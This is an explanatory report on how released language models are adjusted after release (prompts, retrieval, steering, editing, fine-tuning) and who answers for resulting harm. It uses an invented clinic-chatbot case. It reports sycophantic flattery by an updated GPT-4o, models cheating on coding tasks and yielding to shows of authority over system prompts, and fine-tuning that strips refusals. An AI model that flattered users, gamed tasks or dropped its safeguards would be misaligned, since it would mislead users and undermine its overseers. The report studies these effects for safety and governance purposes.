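# Tuning released language models with local data: who controls the behaviour and who answers for harm

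## What does it mean to adjust a language model after its release?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Companies, universities and public laboratories build these models and release them either as online services or as files that anyone can download. Adjusting a released model means changing how it answers. An organisation can train it further on its own examples, put the same instructions before every conversation, give it documents to answer from, or change the settings that control how words are picked.

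People mostly adjust a released model because the general version does not fit the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But the person or organisation that adjusts the model is often not the one that built it, and the work of either may cause a wrong answer.

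### Weights, training and the two meanings of "parameter"

The program contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It has the model predict the next word of some text, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold whatever the model can do with language, in a form that researchers still understand poorly. The file has no line on chest pain that a developer could edit to change the model's answer about it.

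*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail how a Swiss project built two language models, the smaller of which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers. The first stage, pre-training, used up to 4,096 graphics processors and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of openly available text in 1,811 languages. That scale is now ordinary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on a family of models from Meta, also describes an 8-billion-weight model and a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens.

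Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Asked about a rash, it may produce three more questions about rashes, because many web pages continue that way. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. The Apertus team first trained its base models on 4,184,087 examples, mostly requests paired with good replies. It then had the model write ten answers to each of about 450,000 further prompts, and scored them. The reward for any answer was the share of those ten that scored no better, so an answer that equalled or beat eight of them earned 0.8. Training on these rewards makes high-ranking answers more likely and low-ranking ones less likely.

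Most of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing requests, giving warnings and referring people to a doctor, comes from this second stage. This behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, so later training for an unrelated purpose can disturb it.

Engineers also call the weights parameters, but the word has a second meaning that causes confusion. AWS's *Influence response generation with inference parameters*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud company, uses it for values that a customer sets when running the model, which change the pool of candidate words or limit the reply. The best known is temperature. AWS's *Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock now lets you configure inference parameters* (2024) explains that a low temperature keeps the output to expected, common words and a high one allows unusual words. Changing the temperature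 doesn't change any of the weights. A contract that lets a hospital "adjust the model's parameters" could therefore refer to a single setting or to 8 billion weights. Clearer names are "weights" for the numbers that training sets and "generation settings" for the values that a customer picks.

### Why release does not fix behaviour

A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company, and whoever controls the servers can change it at any time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT that weekend had a different assistant from the week before, under the same name and without having changed a setting. The software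 developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had by then gone through five major updates since its launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists remedies that include changes to the model's training and to its system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each conversation.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A downloaded copy stays the same until its holder alters it, which helps a hospital that wants consistent answers over time. But the developer no longer controls that copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction. Websites can delist the files, which stops casual users but not someone who has already stored them.

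People who modify a downloaded model also avoid the largest expense, pre-training. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) observe that this lets groups add abilities to a model at lower cost, which they count as a benefit for languages that no central developer would find time to serve. They worry mainly that the same low cost helps people with bad intentions and makes oversight harder.

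Outsiders can tune some hosted models as well as open-weight ones. Several companies sell fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as a service on the models they host. The customer uploads the examples and the company's machines do the training, so the customer changes the model without direct access to its weights, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights and decides separately, on commercial grounds, whether to let outsiders tune it.

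### The parties

Several parties can influence a single answer from a language model. The original developer trains and releases the model, and a modifier changes it afterwards. A host stores the model's files for download or runs the model on its own machines for others. The deployer puts the model in front of users, and the user asks the question. The state writes the rules for all of them and is often a deployer itself, through its hospitals, schools and ministries. One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops GPT models, hosts them and deploys them in ChatGPT.

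Modifiers are probably the least familiar of these parties, though there seem to be thousands of them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call them downstream developers and define them as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model that someone else developed, including by building software around it. They range from individuals and academics to multinationals, and some mean harm. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, reportedly held over 900,000, many of which seem to be altered versions of others. Models are altered so often largely because it costs little. Among the enhancement techniques Williams and colleagues review, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

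Knowledge and control are both divided between the developer and the modifier. A modifier may know little about how the developer built the underlying model, and can damage its safeguards without noticing. The developer cannot foresee every change that thousands of strangers will make. Williams and colleagues' term "distributed responsibility" describes this situation well enough but does not specify who should do what.

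### Governing a model by adjusting it

Governing a model in this way means choosing its behaviour in advance, checking that it behaves accordingly, correcting it when it does not, and answering for the results. Each of these tasks may fall to a different party or to nobody.

The Apertus team set out its choices in the Swiss AI Charter, which has eleven articles. Under the sixth, which covers licensed fields such as medicine, the model should give educational background rather than advice on a specific case, and should direct people to qualified professionals. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents on the charter. Among those who passed an attention check and took a side, average agreement was 97.3 per cent, and it was lowest, at 92.6 per cent, for this article. The team applied the charter in two ways. During post-training, a second language model used it to judge answers to controversial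 prompts. The developers also put a summary of it in the system prompt they recommend to anyone who runs Apertus as a chatbot. The system prompt is a much weaker control, because a deployer can easily delete the summary.

Written rules can also be too general for how someone later uses the model. A chatbot that tells a person with chest pain to see a doctor in the morning has literally followed a rule to direct people to a qualified professional. The charter does put human safety above abstract considerations, but a health service would want a rule about how soon the person should be seen.

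Open-weight models are harder to check, because the version that matters may not exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The Apertus team partly did this when it tested whether its model would help with weapons. It first disabled the model's refusals, reasoning that an open release cannot rely on them. Its medical checks were lighter. Testers asked why wine baths cure colds, or how to use bleach against a virus, to see whether the model would confirm a dangerous belief. The model mostly avoided doing so, though it did less well in languages with little training data, and the team judged the risk no obstacle to release. These questions would not show whether the model recognises an emergency from a patient's own description, and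 Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus needs "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing" before anyone deploys it.

How a faulty model gets corrected depends on who holds its weights. OpenAI could begin to undo its mistake within three days because it ran the only copy that ChatGPT's users could reach. When a model has been downloaded, whoever runs the copy has to notice the fault and then correct it.

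Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. It is no easier to decide who is accountable when a well-intentioned modification causes harm.

### An invented case: the clinic chatbot

The health service, contractor and patient in this case are fictional. Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is so hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

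A district health service wants a chatbot that can answer patients' questions outside clinic hours, in the language local people use. It hires a contractor, who downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The original developer pre-trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, then trained it to refuse dangerous requests and refer people to professionals. (The smaller Apertus model has the same number of weights and training tokens, but the model in this case is not Apertus.) The model is small enough to run on the health service's own servers, so patients' messages don't have to go to an outside company. The contractor fine-tunes it on 20,000 conversations from local clinics, 20 million tokens in all, and the health service puts it online. Late one evening, a patient writes to the chatbot about chest pain. The chatbot tells the patient to wait until morning, and the patient waits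 and comes to harm.

The model was pre-trained on 750,000 tokens for every token of clinic conversation used to tune it. That ratio is a poor guide to the effect of the tuning, because Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make two well-known models comply with most harmful requests.

Many decisions preceded the answer, in roughly this order:

| Decision | Who took it |
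|---|---|
| Which text to pre-train on, and which safety behaviour to train afterwards | Original developer |
| To release the weights for download, and on what terms of use | Original developer |
| To list the files and keep them available | Host (a public model library) |
| What to require of health chatbots, and of those who alter models | State |
| To offer patients a chatbot, and to hire this contractor | Health service, as deployer |
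| To hand over records of clinic conversations for training | Health service |
| To use this model rather than another | Contractor, as modifier |
| Which 20,000 conversations to train on, and how to prepare them | Contractor |
| How to fine-tune, and what to test before delivery | Contractor |
| To accept the tuned model, with or without tests of its own | Health service |
| What the system prompt contains, which documents (if any) the chatbot can consult, and which generation settings apply | Health service |
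| To open the service at hours when no clinician reads along | Health service |
| To describe the pain to the chatbot, and to follow its advice | Patient, as user |

The original developer never saw any of the clinic conversations. The contractor saw all 20,000 but knew only what the developer had published about the pre-training. The health service knew its patients but had observed neither round of training. A transcript of the exchange can't establish where the advice came from, because the untuned model might have given the same answer to the same message, and the tuned model, at any temperature above zero, might give a better answer if the patient asked again.

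## What does each kind of adjustment change?

When a patient writes to the clinic chatbot, the software puts the system prompt and any fetched documents in front of the message and feeds the combined text to the model. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights and passes on a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer produces a score for every possible next word, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the word. An adjustment can act on the input text, the activations, the weights or the final pick. The holder of an open-weight model can change all of these, while a customer of a hosted model can change only what the host allows.

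### Generation settings

Temperature acts at the very end. The software divides each word's score z by the temperature T, then applies the softmax function, which makes every result positive and makes them add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the chatbot has written "You should" and the next word can only be "wait", with a score of 2, or "call", with a score of 1. The probability of "wait" is 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. "Wait" is more likely at every temperature, because dividing both scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. In this case, a health service that lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to make its chatbot more dependable would make it give the bad advice more often, and about 12 patients in 100 would be told to call instead of 27.

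Other settings limit which words the model can choose. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring words, and top-p keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities reach a given share. With top-p at 0.7 and T = 1, "call" would drop out. The deployer can undo any of this by changing the value back. The settings don't change the model itself, so nobody can tell later which temperature produced an answer unless the deployer logged it.

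### System prompts

A system prompt changes the scores themselves, because the model computes them from all the text it is given. Deployers can usually write one for both hosted and open-weight models, but the benefit is less clear.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put different safety instructions before the same requests and tested 13 models. The instructions covered eight priorities, such as refusing, clarifying or answering, each at three levels of detail. The researchers recorded the share of unsafe requests that a model refused (H) and the share of safe requests that it refused by mistake (F). From these they computed two measures that psychologists use to separate good judgement from mere caution:

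d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 about −1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means it refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84 per cent of unsafe requests and 16 per cent of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If a stricter prompt raises those rates to 93 and 31 per cent, d′ is still about 2, but c falls to about −0.5. The model now refuses more unsafe requests and nearly twice as many safe ones, but is no better at telling them apart.

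Real prompts mostly had this second kind of effect. After allowing for the other factors, the priority named in the prompt accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in d′ and 29 per cent of the variation in c. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more, without reliably improving their judgement. The evidence is stronger for open-weight models, which were tested on 850 requests each, than for the three leading commercial ones, which were tested on 28 to 30.

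The finding concerns refusing requests, so it applies to hospital referrals only by analogy. If it does apply, adding a line about emergencies to the clinic's system prompt would make the chatbot refer more people with heart attacks to hospital, but also more people with heartburn, because the line would not teach it to tell the two apart. A health service might well accept that trade-off.

Users can also try to override the system prompt. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as the order of priority among sources whose instructions conflict. The training works unevenly. In one earlier test reviewed in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), stricter instructions cut cheating on coding tasks from over 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent. In others, models often broke the system prompt's constraints when later input conflicted with them,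 even though nobody was attacking the system, and a show of authority or expertise influenced models more than the formal order of priority did.

Larger models do not necessarily put the deployer's instructions ahead of the user's more often. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that handle both images and text. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the score for following the system prompt against the user's wishes fell from 19.1 for the model with 2 billion weights to 8.4 for the one with 32 billion. The paper attributes this drop to the larger models being better at doing what users ask.

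A prompt that works on one model may fail on another. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), a prompt that assigned a persona made Qwen3-8B much less reliable but hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt that simply urged models to follow instructions better did not help. *One Battle After Another* (2025) found that without a system prompt, Gemini 3 Pro followed its instructions for nearly five fewer turns of conversation, while Llama 4 did slightly better. A health service that changes the underlying model therefore has to retest its prompt.

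A deployer can delete or restore a system prompt in seconds, and saved versions provide a record of what it said. Keeping those versions is increasingly the deployer's job. OpenAI plans to shut down its store of reusable prompts on 30 November 2026, and customers will have to move the text into their own code, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of products due for withdrawal.

### Retrieval

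Retrieval also adds text, but selects it separately for each question. A typical system cuts documents into passages and computes a list of numbers that represents the content of each. It computes a similar list for the patient's message, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. The health service could load its triage protocol this way and replace it on the day the protocol changes. Deployers can do this with hosted models too, since the model only receives text, and can reverse the change by removing the document. A log of the passages retrieved for each answer gives investigators an unusually clear record of what the model had to work from.

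Retrieval has worked far better than changing the weights for giving a model new facts. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, fed a long series of updated facts to an 8-billion-weight reasoning model. The model gave the updated answer 90 per cent of the time with a simple retrieval system and 46 per cent with the best method that altered its weights. On questions that required reasoning from the new fact, the scores fell to 45 and 8 per cent. Retrieval makes answers slower, because the model has more text to process, and it depends on finding the right passage. If a patient writes "tightness", the system may miss a protocol headed "thoracic pain".

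### Steering the activations

Steering leaves both the text and the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how much of v is added to the activations. For example, if two activations are 0.4 and −1.2, the corresponding values in v are 0.5 and 0.3, and α is 2, the activations become 1.4 and −0.6. The common way to build v is to run the model on examples with and without a trait, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead subtracts the original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on identical prompts, so that v captures what the tuning changed.

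Steering requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not normally have. It is easy to reverse, since setting the strength α to zero restores the original model exactly. A record of the adjustment exists only if the operator keeps the vector, the layer and the strength.

Steering appeals over prompting because its strength can be adjusted, but increasing the strength does more damage to the model's output. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They scored how clearly the replies expressed a target concept from 0 to 2, and averaged eleven side effects, including worse mathematics and less fluent text, into a normalised damage score. On the larger model, one of the better steering methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a damage score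 of 0.12. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also doing more damage. These are small models from 2024, and the concepts were not clinical rules, but the comparison gives a health service little reason to prefer steering to a plain-language prompt.

An intervention built in English can also lose some of its benefit in a local language. Yang and colleagues tested their English interventions on the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The written prompt kept all of its benefit, while a vector built by simple subtraction kept 46 per cent.

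Steering can also have counterintuitive side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Strengthening behaviour A could amplify behaviour B even though strengthening B suppressed A. Similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 per cent of these effects, but the paper's forecasting method could rank the likely ones in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector tends to work more reliably when the individual examples behind it point in similar directions, which can be checked before the vector is used.

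### Editing single facts

Suppose the number of the emergency line changes and the old one is in the model's weights. Fact editing tries to change that one association and leave everything else as it was. The usual method looks for the place in the network that most strongly determines the answer, often at the last word of the subject's name. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, set out the mathematics, k stands for the activations that enter a weight matrix W at that point, and m for the output that would lead the model to the new answer. The editor looks for a change Δ such that

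(W + Δ)k ≈ m

The smallest change that achieves this for a single fact is Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk). This change has side effects, because the output for any other input x also shifts by the correction m − Wk multiplied by the overlap of x with k, which is kᵀx / kᵀk. An input that overlaps by half receives half the correction, even if it is unrelated to the emergency line. Methods used in practice add terms that protect a sample of other facts, which reduces the side effects but does not remove them.

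Early reports put the success rate of such edits at about 96 per cent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a rate of 38.5 per cent when they asked edited models ordinary questions. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote and cut off its output at the length of that answer, which hid any later mistakes. After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10 per cent. The models in these tests are old and small, but Ren and colleagues found a similar collapse in newer models for most methods that alter weights.

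A model edited to give a new answer may not have learned a new fact. Liu and colleagues edited models to say, falsely, that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and made thousands of similar changes. On one dataset, a widely used editing method got Llama 3 8B to complete the edited sentences with the new answer 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers added "not" to the sentences, the model still gave that answer 69 per cent of the time. On another dataset the figure was only 6 per cent, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of fact. In a separate test, the researchers asked an edited Qwen model whether the new statements were true. It had produced the new answer in 93 per cent of cases but accepted the statement in only 37 per cent. The edit seems to have made the model associate a name with a word, largely regardless of the rest of the sentence.

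Ren and colleagues suggest that small edits spread because some directions in the space of activations normally carry almost no signal. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction carried about 128 million times as much signal as the weakest. An edit that changes both by the same amount is negligible in the strongest direction but enormous relative to the usual signal in the weakest. The researchers present this as a testable hypothesis. It fits the pattern of failures, and larger distortions went with worse results for several of the methods.

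Standard checks can miss the damage that editing does to a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-weight model through a small set of added weights. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not change, but by one measure its treatment of retrieved documents varied 36 per cent less across unedited facts, which meant it became worse at deciding when to believe a document. This is one author's result and needs repeating, but it is a warning to anyone who plans to edit a model and then rely on retrieval.

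Editing requires access to the weights, so only the host can edit a hosted model. Whoever saved the old weights can restore them, and comparing them with the new weights shows exactly which numbers changed.

### Fine-tuning, with an adapter or in full

Fine-tuning changes the weights by the procedure used in pre-training, on far fewer examples. For each word of an example reply, the model computes how probable that word was, given everything before it. The loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all N words:

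L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(wordₜ | earlier words)

A word to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable word adds a lot. The algorithm then calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. These responses form the gradient, ∇L, and the algorithm moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

W ← W − η∇L

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose the chatbot that scored "wait" at 2 and "call" at 1 is trained on an example in which the nurse wrote "You should call". The model gave "call" a probability of 0.27, so the loss on this word is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. To keep the arithmetic short, we apply the step directly to the two scores instead of to the weights behind them. The gradient is then 0.73 for "wait" and −0.73 for "call". With η at 0.5, the scores become 1.63 and 1.37, and the probability of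 "call" rises to 0.43. A second step raises it to 0.57, so "call" now ranks above "wait", a change that adjusting the temperature could not produce. In a real model, though, training changes weights that also help to answer other questions, so those answers shift too.

An adapter limits how many numbers can move. LoRA, the common kind, freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

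W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.39 per cent of the original number. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the method assumes the changes a new task requires are simple enough to fit into so few dimensions. LoRA mainly saves memory, and it adds a little computation unless the modifier merges the adapter into the model. Chan and colleagues cite work that combined LoRA with storing the weights less precisely and cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15, so the clinic's contractor could fine-tune a model on modest hardware.

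The contractor can restore the original model by removing the adapter. If the contractor has added BA to W and deleted the separate adapter file, restoring the original requires a saved copy, as it does after full fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, a copy is easy to get as long as the original can still be downloaded. The files record how much each weight changed but not which of the 20,000 conversations caused the change, so the training data and the learning rate need a separate record.

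Full fine-tuning usually learns a little more than an adapter. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), models learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning reached 84.63 per cent accuracy and LoRA, an adapter method, reached 82.57 per cent. LoRA was also more sensitive to the learning rate. At the rate chosen in advance, it scored 3.4 points below its best, while full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points below its best.

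In return, many engineers expect an adapter to preserve more of the model's existing knowledge. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning also causes less forgetting if the modifier lowers the learning rate, and could then beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Part of that evidence comes from GPT-2, a very small model by present standards. Still, the health service would be unwise to treat the word "adapter" in a contract as a safeguard, because the learning rate may matter as much and fewer people ask about it.

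Hosts that sell fine-tuning can withdraw it, and OpenAI is doing so. A May 2026 notice on OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) bars new users. According to an email quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. A clinic that had tuned one of these models would lose it on a date set by OpenAI and would have no weights to take away.

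A host can still tune a model for a chosen client. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI was using post-training to adapt ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, because retraining the model would cost too much.

### Preference training and continued pre-training

Fine-tuning on examples shows the model one good reply. Preference training shows it two and tells it which is better. A nurse might read two draft answers about chest pain and mark the one that sends the patient to hospital. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss is

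L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the patient's message, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

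At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The preferred answer's ratio is then four times the rejected answer's and, with β at 0.1, the loss is 0.626. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer fell to 0.8 of its original probability and the rejected one to 0.2, because 0.8 is also four times 0.2. By this measure the training would have succeeded equally well, even though both answers would have become less likely and the lost probability would have gone to other answers that the nurse never read.

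Continued pre-training is the deepest change on the list. The modifier again trains the model to predict the next word, using a large body of ordinary text such as newspapers and medical books in the local language. Every word counts towards the loss, whereas fine-tuning normally counts only the replies. As after any pre-training, the modifier then usually has to add a round of post-training, in this case to restore habits such as referring people to a doctor.

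Anyone who has the model's weights and can pay for the computing can use either preference tuning or continued pre-training. On a hosted model, the options depend on what the host offers, and normally only the host can do continued pre-training. With either method, the modifier can undo the change only by keeping an earlier copy of the model. The useful records for preference tuning are the answer pairs and the names of the people who judged them. For continued pre-training, the useful record is the list of texts.

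### Training rewards examples and writes no rule

If the contractor adds 200 conversations in which a nurse tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, training makes those replies more probable after those messages, but it adds no rule about chest pain to the file. Another patient may describe a feeling like a tight belt around the ribs, and the reply will depend on how the altered weights respond to words that were not in the examples. The contractor cannot predict that reply by inspecting the weights or from a falling loss, which shows only that the model fits its examples better.

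A system prompt states a rule in words, and the model follows it only because earlier training made it likely to follow such text. The rule can therefore stop working if the model is replaced or a user insists. Retrieved protocols have the same weakness.

The remaining option is testing. If 300 realistic messages about chest pain all get the right advice, the true failure rate for such messages could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This limit holds only if the test messages resemble what patients write at night, including their spelling mistakes. It also applies only to the combination of weights, prompt, documents and settings that was tested, so it no longer holds once the health service changes any of them.

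Whoever runs an open-weight model can make every change in this table, so the third column concerns hosted models only.

| Adjustment | What it alters | Who can do it on a hosted model | How to undo it | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation settings | How the software picks words | Deployer, within the host's limits | Reset the value | A log, if kept | Temperature cannot change the ranking of words |
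| System prompt | Text before the conversation | Deployer or host | Delete the text | Saved versions of the text | Adds caution more than judgement; users can override it |
| Retrieval | Documents added to a question | Deployer | Remove the document | Documents and a log of passages | The system may miss the right passage |
| Steering | Activations | Normally the host alone | Set the strength to zero | Vector, layer and strength | Damage grows with strength |
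| Fact editing | A few weight matrices | Host | Restore saved weights | Difference between the files | Most methods fail over many edits |
| Adapter | Small added matrices | Customer, if the host sells tuning | Remove it, unless merged | Adapter file and training data | Sensitive to the learning rate |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all weights | Host, or customer if the host sells it | Restore saved weights | Both sets of weights and training data | Can overwrite earlier abilities |
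| Preference training | Weights or an adapter | Host, or customer if the host sells it | Restore saved weights or remove the adapter | Answer pairs and who judged them | Answers that nobody compared may gain |
| Continued pre-training | Usually all weights | Normally the host alone | Restore saved weights | List of texts | Can weaken trained habits such as referral |

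## What can local training data teach a model, and who chooses the data?

The contractor's 20,000 clinic conversations contain local phrases, the tone nurses take with patients, the names of clinics and thousands of medical judgements. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reproduce all of these at once, but it learns some of them from a hundred examples and barely learns others.

### Language, format and culture

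A model can learn the format of a text from little data. PLLuM is a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions with money from Poland's digital ministry. The institutions further trained open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Early versions mixed Polish and English conventions when they wrote e-mails. In Polish, for example, the line after "Dear Sir," starts with a small letter. Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) report in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* that fewer than 100 well-written e-mails were enough to fix this and several similar points of style.

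Cultural knowledge took far more. The team put 600 questions on Polish history, geography, customs and grammar to versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at successive stages of training, with these scores out of 100:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own chat version | 22.7 | 47.8 |
| Meta's base model, fine-tuned on the Polish examples | 24.7 | 38.7 |
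| Base model with continued pre-training, then the same fine-tuning | 58.0 | 65.2 |
| The same, with preference training added | 60.7 | 66.3 |

With fine-tuning alone, the smaller model scored two points above Meta's version and the larger one scored nine points below Meta's. Most of the gain came from continued pre-training on about 150 billion tokens, 7,500 times as much text as the clinic's contractor has. The clinic conversations could plausibly teach a chatbot to sound like a local nurse, but they won't make up for an underlying model trained on little text in the local language. OpenAI's o1, a general model, scored 89.2 on the same questions, so a health service needs a reason other than test scores to tune a small model, such as keeping patients' messages on its own servers.

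A model can also write grammatically without including local content. In *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), experts marked ten school-leaving essays from each of four models. GPT-4 made 9 errors and no references to Polish culture. A PLLuM model made 20 errors and 16 such references, while the untuned 70-billion-weight Llama made 53 errors and 4 references. Forty essays is a small sample, but the differences are large.

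### Two Nigerian health models

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, fine-tuned two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, one on pregnancy and newborn care and the other on vaccination. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) compared each version with the original on 100 questions. Two doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

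The maternal model's average rating rose from 4.07 to 4.27, and the number of problems the doctors flagged fell from 14 to 7. One doctor noted that the original model had recommended ultrasound scans more often than rural clinics could manage. But the vaccination model's rating fell from 4.25 to 4.03, and its flagged problems rose from 13 to 38. Safety concerns alone rose from 3 to 15, and about two-thirds of them involved advice on keeping vaccines cold.

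Ajibade and colleagues mainly blame the data. The maternal set had over 36,000 question-and-answer pairs, about 32 per cent of them from guides that a doctor had compiled. The vaccination set had some 9,000 pairs, none of them a clinician's work, and GPT-4o had written about 89 per cent of them from official web pages. Since the sets differ in both size and authorship, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Both doctors also work for HelpMum and are co-authors of the paper, though the blinding should have limited any bias.

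The average scores would have given little warning. The rating fell by 5 per cent while the number of flagged problems nearly tripled, and the doctors' overall preference scores for the two vaccination models were almost equal (4.16 for the tuned model and 4.14 for the original). A health service that asked its clinicians only whether they liked the answers might well have put the worse model online.

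### New facts

Suppose the contractor also wants the chatbot to learn the names and services of 40 local clinics. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that first made many engineers wary of this. They put each factual question to a Google model many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it began to give more false answers elsewhere. A simple equation fitted the results well:

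accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Accuracy is a percentage, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6 per cent. Once it has also learned the unknown half, it scores 36.4 per cent. Stopping the training early avoids most of this drop in accuracy, but only because the model has not yet learned most of the unknown facts.

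Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models and looked for the cause. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 per cent and then fell to 78 per cent. When the training set held only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent.

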